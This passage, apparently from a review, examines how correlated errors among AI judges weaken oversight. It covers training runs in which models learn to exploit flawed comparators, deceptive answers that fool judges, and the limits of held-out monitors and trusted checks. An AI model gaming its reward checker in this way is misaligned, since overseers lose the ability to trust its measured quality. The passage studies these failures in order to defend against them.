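A second judge helps only to the extent that it fails on different pairs from the first. If each judge wrongly returns "same" on a share p of differing pairs and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail on a share p² + ρp(1 − p). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among models asked to pick the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. The table applies these correlations to two judges that each wrongly return "same" on 1% of differing pairs, when both must return "same" for a pair to count as the same.

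| Correlation of errors | Both judges wrong | Chance of a false same in 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 0.08% | 33% |
| 0.56 | 0.56% | 94% |

With two leading judges, the search is nearly as easy as with one.

The same correlation limits larger panels. For n judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The three leading judges amount to 1.4 effective votes. The earlier figure of about two effective votes for nine judges comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where the average correlation between judges was 0.39. At that correlation, no panel can exceed about 2.6 effective votes, however large it is.

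Kohli's main task was entailment, which is close to judging sameness. Nine judges labelled 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and their label was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are defensible readings, because the people often disagreed too. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

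Choosing a judge from another company helps little. In Kohli's panel, correlations were only 0.05 higher for pairs of judges from the same family than for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's models.

The judge can also share mistakes with the model it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without reference answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with the judge's. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own (an average correlation of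 0.84). Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges, but it was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate.

Goel and colleagues note that their result is a correlation and doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. A sameness judge also has an easier task, because it sees both answers and doesn't have to decide which is right. The danger is greatest where the judge and the model confuse the same two things, because the model then switches between them and the judge counts the answers as the same.

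More accurate models may make the problem worse. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even when the models came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues reported results that fit this pattern but could not identify the cause.

### Defences and their limits

A developer can keep one comparator out of training and use it only for monitoring. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human markers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o marked the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. The training reward kept rising, but the gap between it and GPT-4o's marks exposed the failure at about step 450.

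A held-out comparator detects exploitation only if it doesn't share the flaw being exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of creative writing in which replies trained to score well with one set of judges also got inflated scores from the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. The held-out comparator also stops being independent if the developer keeps choosing whichever version scores best on it, because that is also a search.

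Fresh human labels are better evidence. After training ends, people can read a random sample of the new model's answer pairs that the comparator marked as the same. If none of 300 such pairs really differ, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted pairs differ, whatever the comparator's sensitivity. The labels no longer apply once training resumes, because the model then writes different answers, and a developer who trains on them can't use them as a test afterwards. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A random sample still supports only a claim about ordinary prompts. To learn how well the comparator resists a hostile user, people have to search for failures themselves and record how many attempts they needed.

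Comparators of different kinds, such as a symbolic checker, a solver and a model judge, tend to fail for different reasons, so the pairs they disagree on are good ones for a person to check. Taking a majority vote loses some of this benefit. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six leading ones, the panel's effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies.

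The form of the comparator also matters. Huang and colleagues trained against a network that returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It also accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of deceptive answer, which many other comparators accepted far more often. They recommend this type for both reasons, although they trained against it only once, on mathematics.

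Repairing a judge's known flaws helps for a while. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers retrained a judge on the weaknesses they had found. False acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and no runs collapsed. A new search against the repaired judge still found exploits that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

Only seven of the reviewed studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. In one, a trusted check on every tenth training step meant that learning was delayed instead of stalling permanently. Preventing a collapse required a trusted check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the answers that the flawed checker rewarded.
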